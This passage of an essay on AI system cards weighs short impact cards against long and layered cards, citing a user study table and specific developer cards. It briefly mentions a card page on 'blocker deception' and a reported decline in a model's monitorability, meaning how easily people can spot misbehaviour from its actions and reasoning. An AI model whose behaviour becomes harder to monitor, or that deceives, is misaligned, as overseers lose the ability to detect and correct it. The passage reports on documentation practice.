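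A label for one use is more promising. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short card that sets out the benefits, risks and safeguards of a single AI system in plain language. They tested it with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant wrote two emails, one arguing for or against each of two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. They used the card for one email and a full report for the other.

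| Group | Email quality out of 5, with report | With card | Average time, with report | With card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The report covered the same content as the card in more detail, so new information does not explain the improvement, though it may in the drug facts box trials. This makes the study better evidence than those trials for brevity and good layout. It also shows that professionals benefit from a short version.

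However, two of the paper's authors rated the emails. They did not know which document each writer had used, but under their scoring guide emails scored higher for making specific points about risks, data and benefits, which the card set out under clear headings. A better email also does not necessarily mean a better decision. Participants were paid to complete a set task, unlike someone who comes across a system card. They read the report and wrote the email in less than ten minutes on average, so the report was far shorter than a 300-page system card.

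Some participants thought the card had too little detail. Only 58 percent of the developers and compliance experts preferred it, compared with 70 percent of the public. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace full reports. In another experiment they cite, non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short version. The travel company could write a card like this for its own assistant, using the developer's system card as one of its sources.

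Mamirov and colleagues propose a different kind of short document, with 20 to 30 standard fields that developers would also publish in machine-readable form. Software could then compare models for people, as the search engine in the privacy experiment did with shops. But few websites adopted the format the engine needed, so a voluntary standard may not spread far. The fields would include the exact name of each benchmark, so a deployer could immediately see whether two scores came from the same test, but developers might still have run different tests.

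Layered cards already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a set of linked web pages, with a change log and a safety overview at the top and separate pages for topics as narrow as "blocker deception". A deployer can open or share just the page it needs. In the study of mutual fund prospectuses, summaries saved people time but did not change what they chose, and layered cards will probably have a similar effect. Someone also needs to check that the layers agree, since in the Fable 5 card they did not at first.

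A developer's own summary can include unflattering findings. OpenAI lists a decline in monitorability among its main findings on GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how easily people can detect misbehaviour from a model's actions and written reasoning.

Shortening the card itself is riskier, because someone has to decide which passages matter. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect very few requests, so an editor might well have cut the passage describing it. The single sentence about chain-of-thought supervision would have been even easier to cut. Companies can also save space by comparing a new model with an old one, as Anthropic did when it summarised the alignment of Claude Opus 5 relative to Fable 5, but readers who want the details then need both cards.

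### The case for length

Specialists need much of what other readers skip. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the chapter on monitorability is 28 pages long and includes results for individual test environments. Researchers can use these results to check whether a good average hides a bad result in one environment, though customers have little use for them. Many cards are too short in places for specialists, because the Index found that developers rarely publish enough about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests.

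Even a specialist doesn't read everything in a system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that a lot of material has to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as he would expect, so he tries to skip it. Such material can become important later, as the self-harm scores for GPT-4o did when they became evidence in the Raine lawsuit.

Writing a long card may also make a company more careful. A company that has to publish a result must run the test and describe the method, and it may find mistakes along the way, as Anthropic did with its earlier cards. But having to describe the hidden safeguard did not stop the company from launching it.

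Any such discipline probably comes from having to report specific methods and results, and a long document may contain few of either. Much of the text that American companies added to their annual reports was so generic that they could have written it without investigating anything.
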